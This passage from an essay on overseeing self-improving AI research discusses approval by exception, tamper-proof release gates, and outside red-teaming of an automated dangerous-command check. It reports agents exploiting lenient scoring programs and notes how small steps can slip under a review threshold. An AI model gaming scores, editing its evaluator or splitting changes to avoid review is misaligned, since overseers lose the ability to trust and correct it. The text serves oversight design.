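The claim about speed is less convincing. Suppose people took part throughout the 30-day cycle and did 9 days of the work instead of 3. Making the other 21 days of work ten times faster would then speed up the whole cycle by a factor of 2.7, compared with 5.3 when people only review. Joint research would have to make up the difference by avoiding wasted work. That is possible, since Anthropic's models seldom improved on a researcher's next step when the step was already good. But Weston and Foerster's position paper reports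 no experiment comparing the two approaches.

They also expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and successful joint research to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself. Their proposal may be a better way to get there, but it doesn't settle who should approve what once people can contribute little to the research.

### People for the exceptions

Under approval by exception, people see only the unusual cases. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a version that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. It blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. A self-improving system might be free to reorganise its notes but need approval for new training data, and be blocked from editing its own evaluator. The hard part is sorting the changes correctly, because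 a dangerous change classed as low-risk would never reach a person.

Ganesan's system scores solutions from 0 to 1 and holds back any change to itself that raises performance by more than 0.3 until a person has reviewed it. A sudden large gain can be a sign of reward hacking, and Ganesan reports that agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round. But three gains of 0.2 would add up to twice the limit without triggering a review. The rule would work better if it counted the total gain since the last human review.

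Approval by exception relies on tests that the system can't alter. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate whose criteria the system can't edit. People can undo any accepted change in a single step. The developers checked the gate's rules against all 72 possible inputs. With the gate in place, a small model raised its accuracy on problems it had not practised on from 20% to 70%. The check is strong evidence that the gate follows its rules, but people still have to decide whether those rules reward the right thing.

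Outside evaluators can help with that, and they can keep some tests secret from the developer as well as from the AI. Apollo Research tested Anthropic's automated check for dangerous commands in this way. Apollo showed Anthropic some attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the check. Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. If Apollo had reused the first set, nobody could have told whether Anthropic had fixed the underlying weakness or only those examples.

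Outside evaluation is too slow for a loop that changes every three hours, so it is better suited to approving tests and releases than single changes. A developer could have people approve the goal and the tests, let a protected gate decide on ten rounds of changes, and then spend a day reviewing the combined result. Once the run began, this would take 54 hours, compared with 270 if each round had its own day of review. The developer would have to keep the loop sealed off until the review ended, and the reviewers would need the authority to discard all ten rounds. Anthropic found that its automated check did much better than people, but it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their businesses run on.
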